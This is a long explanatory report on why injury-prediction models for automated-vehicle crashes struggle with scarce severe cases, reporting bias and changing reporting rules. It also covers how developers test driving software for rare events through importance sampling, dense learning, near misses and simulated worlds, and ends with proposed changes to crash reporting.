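Injury-prediction models for ADS crashes are limited by the small number of severe cases as well as by class imbalance. *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection* (2025) used over 2.3 million vehicle records from Ohio, where non-severe outcomes outnumbered severe ones by about 100 to 1. That ratio is worse than in the ADS data, but the Ohio dataset still contained more than 20,000 severe records, compared with 32 for Li and colleagues. Rebalancing can change the ratio, but it can't supply the variety that thousands of real severe crashes would contain.

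The model's 14 inputs also omit some of the facts that best explain injuries. They include the month, the weather, the posted speed limit and each party's movement, but not the vehicle's speed or the number of people aboard. Crashes at 3 mph and 30 mph can therefore have identical inputs.

### Reweighting, copying and inventing crashes

The simplest remedy is undersampling, which discards crashes from the common class. Li and colleagues trained on 70% of their data, or about 935 crashes without injury, 76 with a minor injury and 22 with a more serious one. Cutting the no-injury crashes to 22, to match the smallest class, would discard nearly 98% of them. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach for Crash Severity Modeling with Imbalanced Data* (2024) warns that undersampling can harm accuracy when the imbalance is very large.

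Cost weighting keeps every record but makes mistakes on rare classes more expensive during training. A common choice of weight for class c is

w = N / (K × n)

where N is the number of training records, K the number of classes and n the number of records in class c. With these data, a mistake on one of the 22 worst crashes would cost about 42 times as much as a mistake on an uninjured one. The model then pays far more attention to those 22, including whatever was peculiar about them. Random oversampling, which copies rare records, has much the same effect and the same weakness.

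The synthetic minority oversampling technique, or SMOTE, makes new records instead of copies. *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* (2025) describes how it takes a real crash from the rare class, finds that crash's nearest neighbours in the same class, and places a new record on the line between the crash and one of them:

new = x + λ(y − x)

Here x and y are the two real crashes and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one crash happened where the speed limit was 25 mph and the other where it was 45 mph, a λ of 0.25 gives a synthetic crash with a speed limit of 30 mph.

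Most of the fields in the ADS data are categories, and interpolation works less well for these because there is no value halfway between, for example, a pedestrian and a pole. Interpolation also can't add much beyond what the real crashes already show. With 22 real crashes and five neighbours for each, every synthetic record lies on one of at most 110 lines joining a crash to a neighbour.

Generative models are more flexible. They learn the overall pattern of the real records and produce new ones that follow it. A generative adversarial network, for example, trains one network to make records and another to distinguish them from real ones. A normalizing flow learns to transform random noise into plausible records. But a plausible record can still have the wrong injury label, and 22 examples give only a poor estimate of the pattern.

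Li and colleagues tried five generators, including SMOTE, with eight classifiers. Each generator's best pairing had a balanced accuracy between 35.0% and 37.7% on validation data, so the choice of generator made little difference. They chose a normalizing flow with TabPFN, a pretrained model designed for small tables.

Higher recall can also come with more false alarms. *Novel Dynamic Batch-Sensitive Adam Optimiser for Vehicular Accident Injury Severity Prediction* (2026), a study of ordinary road crashes, used SMOTE with a filter for noisy records. Its model identified 93% of fatal crashes, but only 29% of the crashes it labelled fatal were fatal.

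Even 29% is probably too high. The study's class counts suggest that it tested the model on rebalanced data, in which fatal crashes made up 4.5% of the records instead of the original 0.2%. If the model raised false alarms at the same rate on the original mix, only about one in 60 of the crashes it labeled fatal would be fatal. Researchers should therefore rebalance only the training data, as both *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* and Li and colleagues did.

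### Screening the synthetic crashes

Li and colleagues developed a way to reject bad synthetic records before training. They set the target size for a rare class at the geometric mean of its original size and the size of the largest class. For the worst injuries, this is √(22 × 935), or about 144 records, of which 122 would be synthetic. They generated more candidates than they needed and kept the best.

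A committee of other models, trained only on real crashes, judged each candidate. The study used up to four checks:

- how much probability the committee gave, on average, to the candidate's injury label,
- how far that probability exceeded the one for the next most likely label,
- what share of the committee chose the label outright, and
- how close the candidate lay to its 15 nearest neighbours in a reference set.

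The study ranked candidates by Pareto dominance, which avoids having to choose weights for the checks. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every check and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates rank first.

The researchers tested all 16 combinations of the four checks, and the best one left out the vote. They suggest that requiring outright agreement rejects useful records in regions where real data are sparse, because reasonable models disagree there.

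This is a sensible filter, but the committee's only examples of severe crashes were the same 22 records used to train the generator. Screening moved the synthetic records only slightly closer to real crashes of the same class. For the worst class, the share of neighbours with the same label rose from about 9% to 10%, and the rest were crashes with a lesser injury or none.

### Two more crashes found

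The test set was the other 30% of the data, or about 444 crashes: 401 without injury, 33 with a minor injury and ten with a more serious one. The study repeated the whole procedure with five random splits and averaged the results. The counts below are calculated from its published scores.

| | Always "no injury" | Synthetic records, unscreened | Synthetic records, best screening |
|---|---|---|---|
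| Accuracy | 90.5% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 33.3% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Recall, minor injury | 0% | 12.1% | 17.6% |
| Minor-injury crashes found, of 33 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Moderate or worse crashes found, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uninjured crashes wrongly flagged, of 401 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Screening raised recall for minor injuries by nearly half, but this amounted to finding about two more crashes per test set. Over the five splits, the model found 29 of 165 minor-injury crashes instead of 20.

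Some of this gain may be luck. Recall had a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points across splits, slightly more than the gain itself. The study also chose the best of the 16 combinations by their scores on the test data, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. But all 15 combinations with any screening had higher balanced accuracy than the one without, so screening probably helps a little.

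The study's main results table has no column for the worst class, but its recall follows from the other scores. Call the three recalls R₀ for no injury, R₁ for minor injury and R₂ for anything worse. Three times the balanced accuracy of 0.3765 is 1.1295, and subtracting the minor-injury recall of 0.1758 leaves

R₀ + R₂ = 0.9537

An accuracy of 0.8743 means 388.2 correct answers out of 444. About 5.8 of those were minor injuries, so

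401R₀ + 10R₂ = 382.4

Both equations can be true only if R₂ is practically zero. A single correct answer in the five test sets would have made it 0.02, and the published scores are precise enough to rule that out. The same calculation gives zero for the unscreened model. Li and colleagues confirm the result later in the paper, where they report that the model's "hard-label performance" for this class, which is based on its final answers rather than the probabilities behind them, is zero.

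Even the recall of zero is an imprecise estimate, because a model that finds a quarter of severe crashes in the long run would still miss all ten in a test set about 6% of the time. The five test sets overlap, so they don't amount to 50 independent crashes. Measuring a recall of around 50% to within ten percentage points would take nearly 100 severe crashes in the test set. With the same split of the data, that would require more than 300 severe crashes in total, ten times as many as the file contains from four years.

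### What a merged class conceals

Li and colleagues' most severe class combines deaths with moderate and serious injuries. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which defines the fields in the older file, classifies an injury as moderate if someone sought medical treatment short of a hospital or emergency visit, and as serious if it required hospitalization or emergency treatment. A visit to the family doctor about a sore neck therefore counts the same as a fatality. Even a model that predicted this class well might not identify any of the factors that make a crash fatal.

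The injury labels are also rough. They record the highest injury "confirmed or alleged", and IIHS told NHTSA that it was unclear whether the levels follow KABCO, the injury scale that US police use. A researcher who adds police data to get a larger number of severe cases may therefore be mixing two definitions of severity.

Merging all injuries into one class hides even more. A model that found all 109 of Li and colleagues' minor-injury crashes and none of the 32 more severe ones would have a respectable 77% recall for "injury" but would be useless for preventing serious harm.

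### Pooling robotaxis with driver assistance

Researchers with too few ADS crashes sometimes add crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) reduced 2,703 pooled records to 2,380 and sorted them into four groups using k-means, a clustering algorithm. K-means assigns each record to the group with the closest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

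One group consisted mainly of Level 4 crashes. Its average speed limit was 28 mph, 47% of its crashes happened at intersections, and 40% of the vehicles had stopped beforehand. The other three groups mainly involved Level 2 Teslas going straight on fast highways. One of those three also had a large share of unknown values, so missing data probably helped define it.

The algorithm's output largely reflected which system was driving, unsurprisingly, because the level of automation was among its inputs. Palit and colleagues also turned categories into numbers before measuring distances, which can make two carmakers seem similar only because their code numbers are close.

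They then searched each group for rules of the form "if A, then usually B". The strongest rule in the Level 4 group was that if Zoox reported a crash on a dry road, the vehicle was a Toyota. This rule held every time, but it only reflects which cars Zoox used for testing and doesn't explain why they crashed.

Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation*, kept the two kinds of vehicle apart. They compared 1,001 Level 2 crashes from the federal file with 548 Level 4 crashes from California's reports. The crashes had little in common:

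| | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| On a highway | 67% | 2% |
| Vehicle speed of 20 mph or less | 13% | 80% |
| Consumer at the wheel | 98% | 18% |
| No injury | 89% | 66% |

A pooled file would hold about 670 Level 2 highway crashes and 11 Level 4 ones, so a model trained on it would base its freeway estimates for robotaxis almost entirely on private cars under human supervision. Those estimates become more misleading as robotaxis move onto faster roads. *Driving with Influence* (2026) notes that Level 2 systems have mostly kept to motorways and ADS vehicles to slower roads, but that both are expanding into new conditions.

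Ding and colleagues report that statistical tests rejected a single model for both groups of crashes with over 99% confidence. One of those tests is doubtful as printed. It compares a pooled model with two separate ones, which together should fit at least as well if they use the same variables, but the published log-likelihoods show them fitting worse (−382 against −323). The other tests applied each group's model to the other group's crashes and do not have this problem. The differences in roads and speeds would justify separate models anyway.

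The injury figures in the last row make Level 2 crashes look milder than Level 4 ones. This is hard to believe, because the Level 2 crashes were highway collisions that had to be fairly serious to require a report. The study probably counted a crash as "no injury" if nobody had reported or claimed an injury, which would include many Level 2 crashes whose severity the manufacturer did not know.

Samadi, Javid and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Assessment of Crash Severity in ADS and ADAS-L2 Involved Crashes*, handled the unknowns differently and got the opposite result. They removed the 82% of 2,193 Level 2 records that had no known severity. This raised the share of fatal crashes from 2.2% of the full file to about 12% of the roughly 387 remaining records. Their best model then identified 97.9% of the injury crashes among the Level 2 records it was tested on. That score is weak evidence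 of how the model would perform on the excluded crashes, and the researchers themselves warn of selection bias.

### How selective reporting changes the odds

A short calculation shows how large such a bias can be. Suppose a share p of all crashes are severe, so the true odds of a severe crash are p / (1 − p). Severe crashes get into the database with probability s, and other crashes with probability m. The database then holds severe and other crashes in the proportion ps to (1 − p)m, so

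observed odds = true odds × (s / m)

Suppose private cars with driver assistance have 10,000 crashes, 100 of them severe. If the manufacturer learns of 80% of the severe crashes and 10% of the rest, its database will contain 80 severe crashes and 990 others. Severe crashes will then make up 7.5% of the database, although their true share is 1%. A robotaxi fleet with the same true share, whose operator reported every crash, would appear far safer even though its crashes were no milder.

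Crashes in news reports are much more severe than those in official data. *AVOID*, a public dataset of automated-vehicle crashes (Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023), includes 52 cases from news and social media, 43.8% of which involved a death or an incapacitating injury. In Ding and colleagues' official Level 2 data, only 6% of cases involved even a moderate injury. By these measures, the odds of a bad outcome are about 12 times as high in the news sample. Adding news stories to the training data would supply more severe crashes, but a model trained on them would learn which crashes journalists cover.

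If s / m is the same in all conditions, the bias in a logistic regression only adds a constant to the predicted log-odds and leaves the estimated effects of darkness or speed unchanged. Oversampling deliberately introduces the same kind of bias, but the researcher knows how many records were added and can correct for them afterwards. Li and colleagues' model needed a correction, because it gave minor injuries an average probability of 13.5% on the test data, although only 7.4% of the crashes had one.

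Reporting is seldom so uniform. Suppose a manufacturer learns of 80% of severe crashes everywhere, but only 40% of other crashes on highways and 10% on streets. The odds of a severe outcome among recorded crashes would then be twice the true odds on highways and eight times the true odds on streets. If the true odds were the same on both, they would appear four times as high on streets. Road type would then look like an important predictor in the model, and nothing in the database would reveal the mistake.

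Reporting rules can create an apparent difference in injury severity even when every reportable crash is reported. In *New insights into factors affecting the severity of autonomous vehicle crashes*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2025) combined federal and California data from 2015 to 2022. They found that slight injuries were more likely in crashes with driver assistance engaged and less likely in those with an ADS engaged. The difference may be real, but the federal order had a much lower reporting threshold for ADS crashes than for Level 2 driver-assistance crashes, which could produce the same pattern by itself.

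### A model trained before June 2025

Li and colleagues trained their model on data ending in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor ADS crashes. Those data were therefore collected under reporting rules that no longer apply.

The model is not easy to correct for the new threshold, because the threshold mainly removes crashes in which something else hit the ADS vehicle, often while the vehicle was stationary. If it removed crashes without injuries at random, a researcher could rescale the model's odds of injury. With 40% of those crashes gone, for example, the odds would be multiplied by 1 / 0.6.

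In the study, 802 of the ADS vehicles had stopped or parked before the crash and 675 had not. Suppose 40 of the 802 crashes (5%) and 101 of the 675 (15%) caused an injury. If the new rule removes half of the crashes without injuries from the stationary group, 421 crashes remain and the group's injury rate rises to 9.5%. A model trained on the old data would still predict 5%. It would also overestimate the difference between the groups, predicting that crashes of moving vehicles are three times as likely to cause an injury when the ratio in the new data is about 1.6.

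According to a notice in the *Federal Register*, the amended order also removed form fields that NHTSA did not consider critical to safety. Models can't use those fields as inputs for crashes reported since the change.

A random split doesn't reveal any of this, because it puts crashes from the same years into both the training and test sets. A fairer test would train the model on earlier crashes and test it on later ones, which would also show whether patterns from the years when cars had test drivers still hold for cars with nobody at the wheel. For crashes after June 2025, however, the researcher would have to work out whether a drop in performance came from changes in the fleet or from the change in reporting rules, with hardly any severe crashes to judge by.

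### What the models are still good for

A weak model may be better than none for sorting reports for human reviewers. In each test set, Li and colleagues' best model correctly flagged about six crashes with minor injuries and wrongly flagged about 19 with no injuries. Picking 25 crashes at random would find about two with minor injuries. The model could therefore help reviewers with reports of unknown severity, as long as nobody treats an unflagged report as harmless.

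The model's probabilities contain slightly more information than its final predictions. Its average probability of a moderate or worse injury was about 1% where the speed limit was 35 mph or lower, 2.4% at 40 to 45 mph and 2.7% at 50 mph or above. If the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, its probability of a minor injury rose to 39%. Both patterns make physical sense, but they don't require machine learning. A regulator could read every report with a vulnerable road user or a speed limit of at least 40 mph, at most 261 of the 1,477 reports.

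Other patterns are probably noise. The model associated June with worse injuries, but the 32 crashes average fewer than three per calendar month, so chance in one or two Junes could explain the association. Li and colleagues consider the result too limited to support a seasonal explanation. They present their findings as guidance for choosing test scenarios and improving reports, and say that deployment decisions also need mileage data, simulation and on-road monitoring.

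Some researchers are trying to estimate injuries without relying on so few reports. *Exploring Effects of ADS on Crash Injury Distribution* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan project, combines field data with two kinds of simulation, one of the roughly three seconds before an unavoidable crash and one of the 100 to 150 milliseconds of the impact. Decades of knowledge about crashes with human drivers can fill part of the gap, because the force on a passenger at a given impact speed doesn't depend on whether software or a person was driving. It is harder to predict which impacts an ADS would fail to avoid, and at what speed, because the researchers still need to know how it drives.

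## How do developers train and test driving software for rare events?

Developers train driving software mainly on recordings from their own fleets and on simulated driving. Public crash files can't replace either, because they consist of forms with short narratives and contain no video or second-by-second record of how anyone moved.

In imitation learning, the software learns from recordings to predict what a competent driver would do next. NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 driving model on 80,000 hours of driving, probably selected from more than a million, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). In reinforcement learning, the software drives in a simulator and adjusts itself to improve a score that penalizes crashes.

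Both methods are weak at handling dangerous situations because most driving is uneventful. For example, a car traveling at 20 mph might cut in 30 feet ahead of a robotaxi traveling at 30 mph. Robotaxis encounter cut-ins all day, but nearly all are harmless, so a fleet's recordings contain hardly any that lead to a crash.

### Test scenarios from crash files

Developers can still use crash files to help choose which sequences of events to test. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) looked at 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself, and coded each narrative as a sequence of events. In three of them, for example, another road user merged left, the automation disengaged, and the other road user hit the automated car.

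Song and colleagues measured how much two strings differed by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the crashes into seven groups. In the largest group of 57 crashes, the automated car had usually stopped before something hit it. Another 13 crashes involved hesitation, such as stopping, moving off and stopping again.

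A developer can combine one of these sequences with a type of road, the weather and the lighting to make a test. But the sequence doesn't include the gap between the vehicles or their speeds, which determine whether a crash after a cut-in is easy or impossible to avoid. The patterns also changed from year to year. In 92% of the sequences, another road user ended up hitting the automated car, so tests based only on them would neglect the crashes in which the car does the hitting.

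Companies have much richer data but rarely share them. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees who work with crash and near-crash records. The employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and sharing it even within a company could be politically difficult. Outsiders can therefore propose a test in which another vehicle cuts in, but they usually can't match its gaps and speeds to those a fleet has encountered.

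### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) named the underlying problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, which makes it hard to measure or improve the software's safety.

Suppose one cut-in in a million ends in a crash, and a developer simulates n cut-ins drawn at random from ordinary traffic. If p is the probability of a crash, the developer should expect np crashes, and the actual number will typically differ from that by about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is therefore about

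√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

To reduce the error to 10%, np has to be 100, which takes 100 million simulated cut-ins. At ten seconds each, that is about 32 years of driving. Many computers running a simple simulator could finish quickly. Using a simulator that also generates what the cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) would detect would be expensive, and the developer would have to repeat the test for every new version of the software.

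Serious crashes are even rarer. According to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), Baidu launched a simulator in November 2026 that can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, or about 23 million miles a year. The human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. If the simulator reproduced ordinary traffic, equally safe software would take about two years at that rate to be involved in a fatal crash.

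Rarity also interferes with learning. A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that improves its average score. It estimates that direction from a batch of n examples:

g = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the adjustment calculated from example i. Liu and Feng assume that the adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out on average, and that only those from critical examples, such as cut-ins that end in a crash or nearly do, have a consistent direction. The ordinary examples then add only noise, so setting their adjustments to zero leaves the average of g unchanged. If ordinary and critical examples also produce adjustments of similar size, the variance of g falls to at most its original value multiplied by the share of examples that are critical. With one critical example in a million, the typical error would fall by a factor of at least 1,000.

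The assumption can hold only for software that already drives competently, since software learns to keep its lane and yield from ordinary driving. In 2022 Liu and Feng still described automated cars as significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's injury record since then suggests that developers can make substantial safety progress despite the curse, though its record on deaths remains inconclusive.

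Developers need more than crash records to train driving software for rare events. Liu and Feng argue that the training set also needs near misses, because the software has to learn from the cut-ins it handled well, and that it should leave out the uneventful seconds before the other car moves. Tesla has proposed finding useful moments by comparing what the software would have done with what the human driver did. New examples like these add variety, unlike the copied crash records in injury-prediction models.

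### Making dangerous cut-ins common

A simulator can make dangerous cut-ins far more common than they are on the road, and the developer can then correct for the exaggeration. This is importance sampling. The estimate of the crash probability becomes

p ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a simulated event and I is 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is the probability of that event in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. A crash that the simulator has made 1,000 times too common counts for only a thousandth of a crash.

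Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is severe, 1% of severe cut-ins end in a crash, and milder ones never do. The overall crash probability is again one in a million. If the developer makes half of the simulated cut-ins severe, each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 trials there would be about 10,000 severe cut-ins and 100 crashes, and the estimate would be 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The error is still about 10%, with 5,000 times fewer trials.

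The method can fail without any visible sign. Suppose one in two million mild cut-ins also ends in a crash, perhaps because the software misreads a trailer. The true probability is then 1.5 in a million. But the 10,000 mild trials would almost certainly include no such crash, so the estimate would usually be a third too low and look just as precise as before.

### The dense learning experiment of 2023

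In real traffic, many cars make decisions several times a second. The weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights for all those decisions, and multiplying so many together usually makes the results vary wildly between drives. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by letting the surrounding cars drive normally nearly all the time. Only a selected car at a selected moment made a dangerous move, so most of the decision weights stayed close to one.

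A neural network learned when to make those moves. During training, the researchers kept only the moments when a crash was realistically possible within about a second and linked them together, which is why the method is called "dense". In a preliminary test, the network controlled the eight cars nearest to an automated car and earned a reward only for causing a crash. With 99.3% of the time steps removed, it learned to cause crashes, whereas the same algorithm learned nothing useful from the full data. In one of these crashes, a car cut in and made the automated car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and caused a collision.

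The main experiment measured crash rates. Feng and colleagues counted how many tests each method needed for the margin of error to fall to 30% of the estimate.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Dense learning | Times fewer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
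| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The figure of 190 million tests follows from the error formula. In ordinary simulated traffic, the crash probability per test on the two-lane highway was 1.58 in ten million. For n tests with crash probability p, the 90% margin of error as a fraction of p is 1.645/√(np). Setting that equal to 0.3 gives n = 190 million, with about 30 expected crashes.

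Dense learning raised the share of tests that ended in a crash by a factor of about 20,000 but cut the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. The actual number was nearly ten times higher because some crashes carried much more weight than others.

In the track tests, a real Lincoln ran open-source driving software and responded to surrounding cars that existed only in a simulator. The ordinary-traffic figures in those rows are calculations, since no one ran 25 million tests on a track.

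Applying the experiment's results to real crashes requires assuming that the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, including in the moments before a crash. Feng and colleagues built the simulated traffic from recordings of human driving and showed that their accelerated method matched their own slower simulation in the rate of each type of crash and in crash severity. But they did not compare the predicted rate with crashes of the same software on public roads, which are so rare that the comparison would have been nearly impossible.

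Researchers have since treated dense learning as one of several tools. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as evidence that learning methods can expose failures. The paper proposes giving the software continuous feedback about nearby risk instead of a rare penalty for crashing.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes. The usual measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In the example, a 30-foot gap closing at 10 mph (14.7 feet per second) gives the robotaxi about two seconds.

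*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) measured the shortest time to collision in each simulated drive and estimated how often that time would fall below a safety threshold. It argued that nobody can write a complete definition of correct driving. For instance, whether a car is correct to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck depends on whom it endangers.

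Near-miss measures such as time to collision are useful only if near misses and crashes share the same causes, so that reducing one reduces the other. That is plausible for cut-ins but less so for other crashes. A car three feet ahead and moving at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, although it is dangerously close. A measure that covers only the road ahead also misses crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi from behind, which are among the most common. Feng and colleagues therefore also checked post-encroachment time and the distance between bumpers. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

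Companies keep most near-miss records private, so outsiders can't check whether fleets or software versions with more near misses later have more crashes.

Extreme value theory goes a step further and uses the near misses to estimate how often a crash would happen. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For cut-ins with a time to collision below one second, the theory gives the probability that the shortfall exceeds y seconds as approximately

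(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly extreme cases become rarer. A crash corresponds to a shortfall of the full second, so y = 1.

Suppose that a fleet has recorded 100,000 cut-ins, of which 100 fell below one second, and that σ is 0.25 seconds. The formula gives one crash in about 165,000 cut-ins if ξ is −0.1, and one in about three million if ξ is −0.2. A sample of 100 near misses is too small to distinguish these values reliably, because the standard error of ξ would be about 0.09.

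The extrapolation also assumes that a crash is just a more extreme near miss. If the robotaxi brakes well for every car it detects but occasionally fails to detect one, the resulting crashes have a different cause from the near misses, which therefore can't be used to predict them. Researchers have tested the method on human traffic at intersections by comparing its forecasts with recorded crashes, and the agreement has been uneven. For driverless fleets, public data include no near misses and too few serious crashes to make the comparison.

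### Replaying real crashes

A reconstruction starts from a real crash. Investigators work out the vehicles' paths and speeds from skid marks, damage and recordings, and a simulator replaces one of the human drivers with the driving software. If one car cut in front of another, for example, the software would drive the car behind, and the test would show whether it braked in time.

In 2021 Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and most of them when it replaced the other driver.

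The result depends on the assumptions that the software would have reached the same place at the same moment and speed, and that the other driver would have done the same thing however the software drove. The second assumption is reasonable for a driver who never saw the robotaxi but weaker for one who was reacting to it. More importantly, the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it can show that the software avoids human mistakes but not whether it makes new ones, such as dragging a pedestrian while pulling over, as a Cruise car did in 2023.

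Replays also lack the camera views they need when the software swerves where the original car went straight. Waymo (2026) acknowledges that simulators which only reconstruct recorded scenes break down visually when the new route differs too much from the original.

### Generated worlds

The newest simulators use generative models called world models to fill in those missing views. Waymo introduced one in February 2026, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's model produces camera and lidar data. Engineers can change what the robotaxi does, rearrange the other road users, or describe new weather in words. For example, they could repeat a recorded cut-in in fog with half the gap. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have detected.

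NVIDIA has a similar system called OmniDreams, which can show a right turn at an intersection where the recorded car drove straight. Baidu says it already uses its simulator, Apollo World, to train its robotaxis.

Training on generated scenes helps only if the sensor data resemble real data in the ways that matter to the software and other road users react realistically. A scene can look real to a person and still differ from what a lidar would record. The approach has some support, as Sandhaus and colleagues cite research in which retraining on generated dangerous events improved performance. Waymo's announcement includes videos and describes the model's realism, but does not compare simulated failure rates with real ones.

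A good simulator score is also limited evidence of real-world safety. KE:SAI trained a small, camera-only driving model in under a day, and the model beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 in the AlpaSim simulator. The result is useful for comparing training methods, but it doesn't show which model would crash less on a real street.

Generated scenes usually can't provide a crash rate. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant. Nobody knows how often a robotaxi will meet an elephant, so P(x) in the importance-sampling formula is unknown. Engineers can test whether the car stops, but they can't tell how much the result should affect an estimate of its safety. Fleets have recorded enough cut-ins to estimate how often each gap and speed occurs, so engineers can weight the results of those tests.

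### Hazards that nobody included

The main objection to all these methods is that a simulator covers only the hazards that its designers thought of or its data contain. The importance-sampling formula gives the right answer on average only if every event that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the simulator. Weighting cannot correct for a hazard that the model of real traffic leaves out. Feng and colleagues modeled other vehicles and the shape of the road, which they call two of the six layers in a full description of a driving scene. The other layers include weather and temporary changes such as roadworks.

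World models partly make up for the lack of data on rare events, since Genie 3 learned from videos of things that no Waymo had encountered. But simulating a hazard doesn't ensure that the driving software can handle it. Waymo's February announcement included a simulated cul-de-sac under flood water, with furniture floating in it. On April 20, an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed for a flooded lane on a 40 mph road and then drove into the water. ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) put the resulting recall at up to 3,791 vehicles.

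It is unclear from the announcement whether Waymo used such scenes to test its cars, and a cul-de-sac is not a fast road. Still, the designers had evidently thought of floods, and the software had detected this one. They had missed, or had not tested enough, a particular combination of speed and standing water. A developer could miss a similar combination with cut-ins by testing thousands of them on dry roads and few on wet ones.

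Developers reply that simulation is only one of their safeguards, and that road testing and fleet monitoring catch what it misses. In the flood case, monitoring worked quickly. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps the same day, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). The company also looked for similar situations elsewhere.

However, repairs made after an incident can take several attempts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that a Waymo safety committee began a series of meetings about freeway construction zones on the same day as the flood incident. Waymo then recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into such zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, after California had barred it from the state's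 freeways, Waymo announced another recall because cars had driven into closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

Monitoring also reveals hazards only as fast as the fleet encounters them. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take, on average, two and a half weeks to encounter a hazard that occurs once every 10 million miles, and nearly five years to encounter one that occurs once every billion miles. The first encounter could be harmless, as it was in San Antonio, or fatal.

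Developers can use the Good–Turing rule to estimate how likely a fleet is to encounter a new type of event. The probability that the next event will be of a type never seen before is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If engineers sort 10,000 emergency stops by cause and 50 causes appear only once, about one in 200 future stops should have a new cause. The estimate depends on how finely they sort the causes, and it does not measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

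Some failures appear only when many cars have trouble at once. When streets in San Francisco flooded in November 2026, several Waymos stopped in or near the water and blocked traffic, and the company suspended service for the rest of the day. One rider said three remote specialists took half an hour to move the car to another lane, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). During a power cut the year before, 1,600 Waymos stalled because each needed a human to confirm that it could pass the dead traffic lights, and the requests overwhelmed the staff. Even a realistic simulation of one car at one intersection would not have revealed that overload.

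## Which reporting changes would help, and what are the objections?

NHTSA rejected most of the changes that commenters requested in 2026, but commenters can request them again when the agency drafts the permanent regulation. IIHS requested the most changes, mainly to make the crash file usable for research. Consumer Reports wants less information kept confidential and fewer grounds for not reporting. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association for carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, objects to continuing the order in its current form.

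| Proposal | Main supporters | Gap it would close | Gap it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly mileage by place | IIHS | Missing exposure data | Too few serious crashes |
| One record per crash | IIHS | Duplicates and conflicting versions | Crashes nobody reported |
| Standard codes for injury, damage and crash type | IIHS | Reports that don't match police data | Facts the company doesn't know |
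| Short form for minor crashes | IIHS | Trivial and serious crashes mixed together | Minor crashes nobody detects |
| Limits on redaction | IIHS, Consumer Reports | Narratives the public can't read | Facts the narratives omit |
| Automatic crash notification | NTSB | Level 2 crashes the carmaker never hears about | Older cars and light collisions |
| Fuller crash recorders | NTSB | Doubt about whether the automation was on | Crashes nobody investigates |
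| Near-miss reporting | Some commenters | Warnings that come before a crash | An uncertain link between near misses and crashes |

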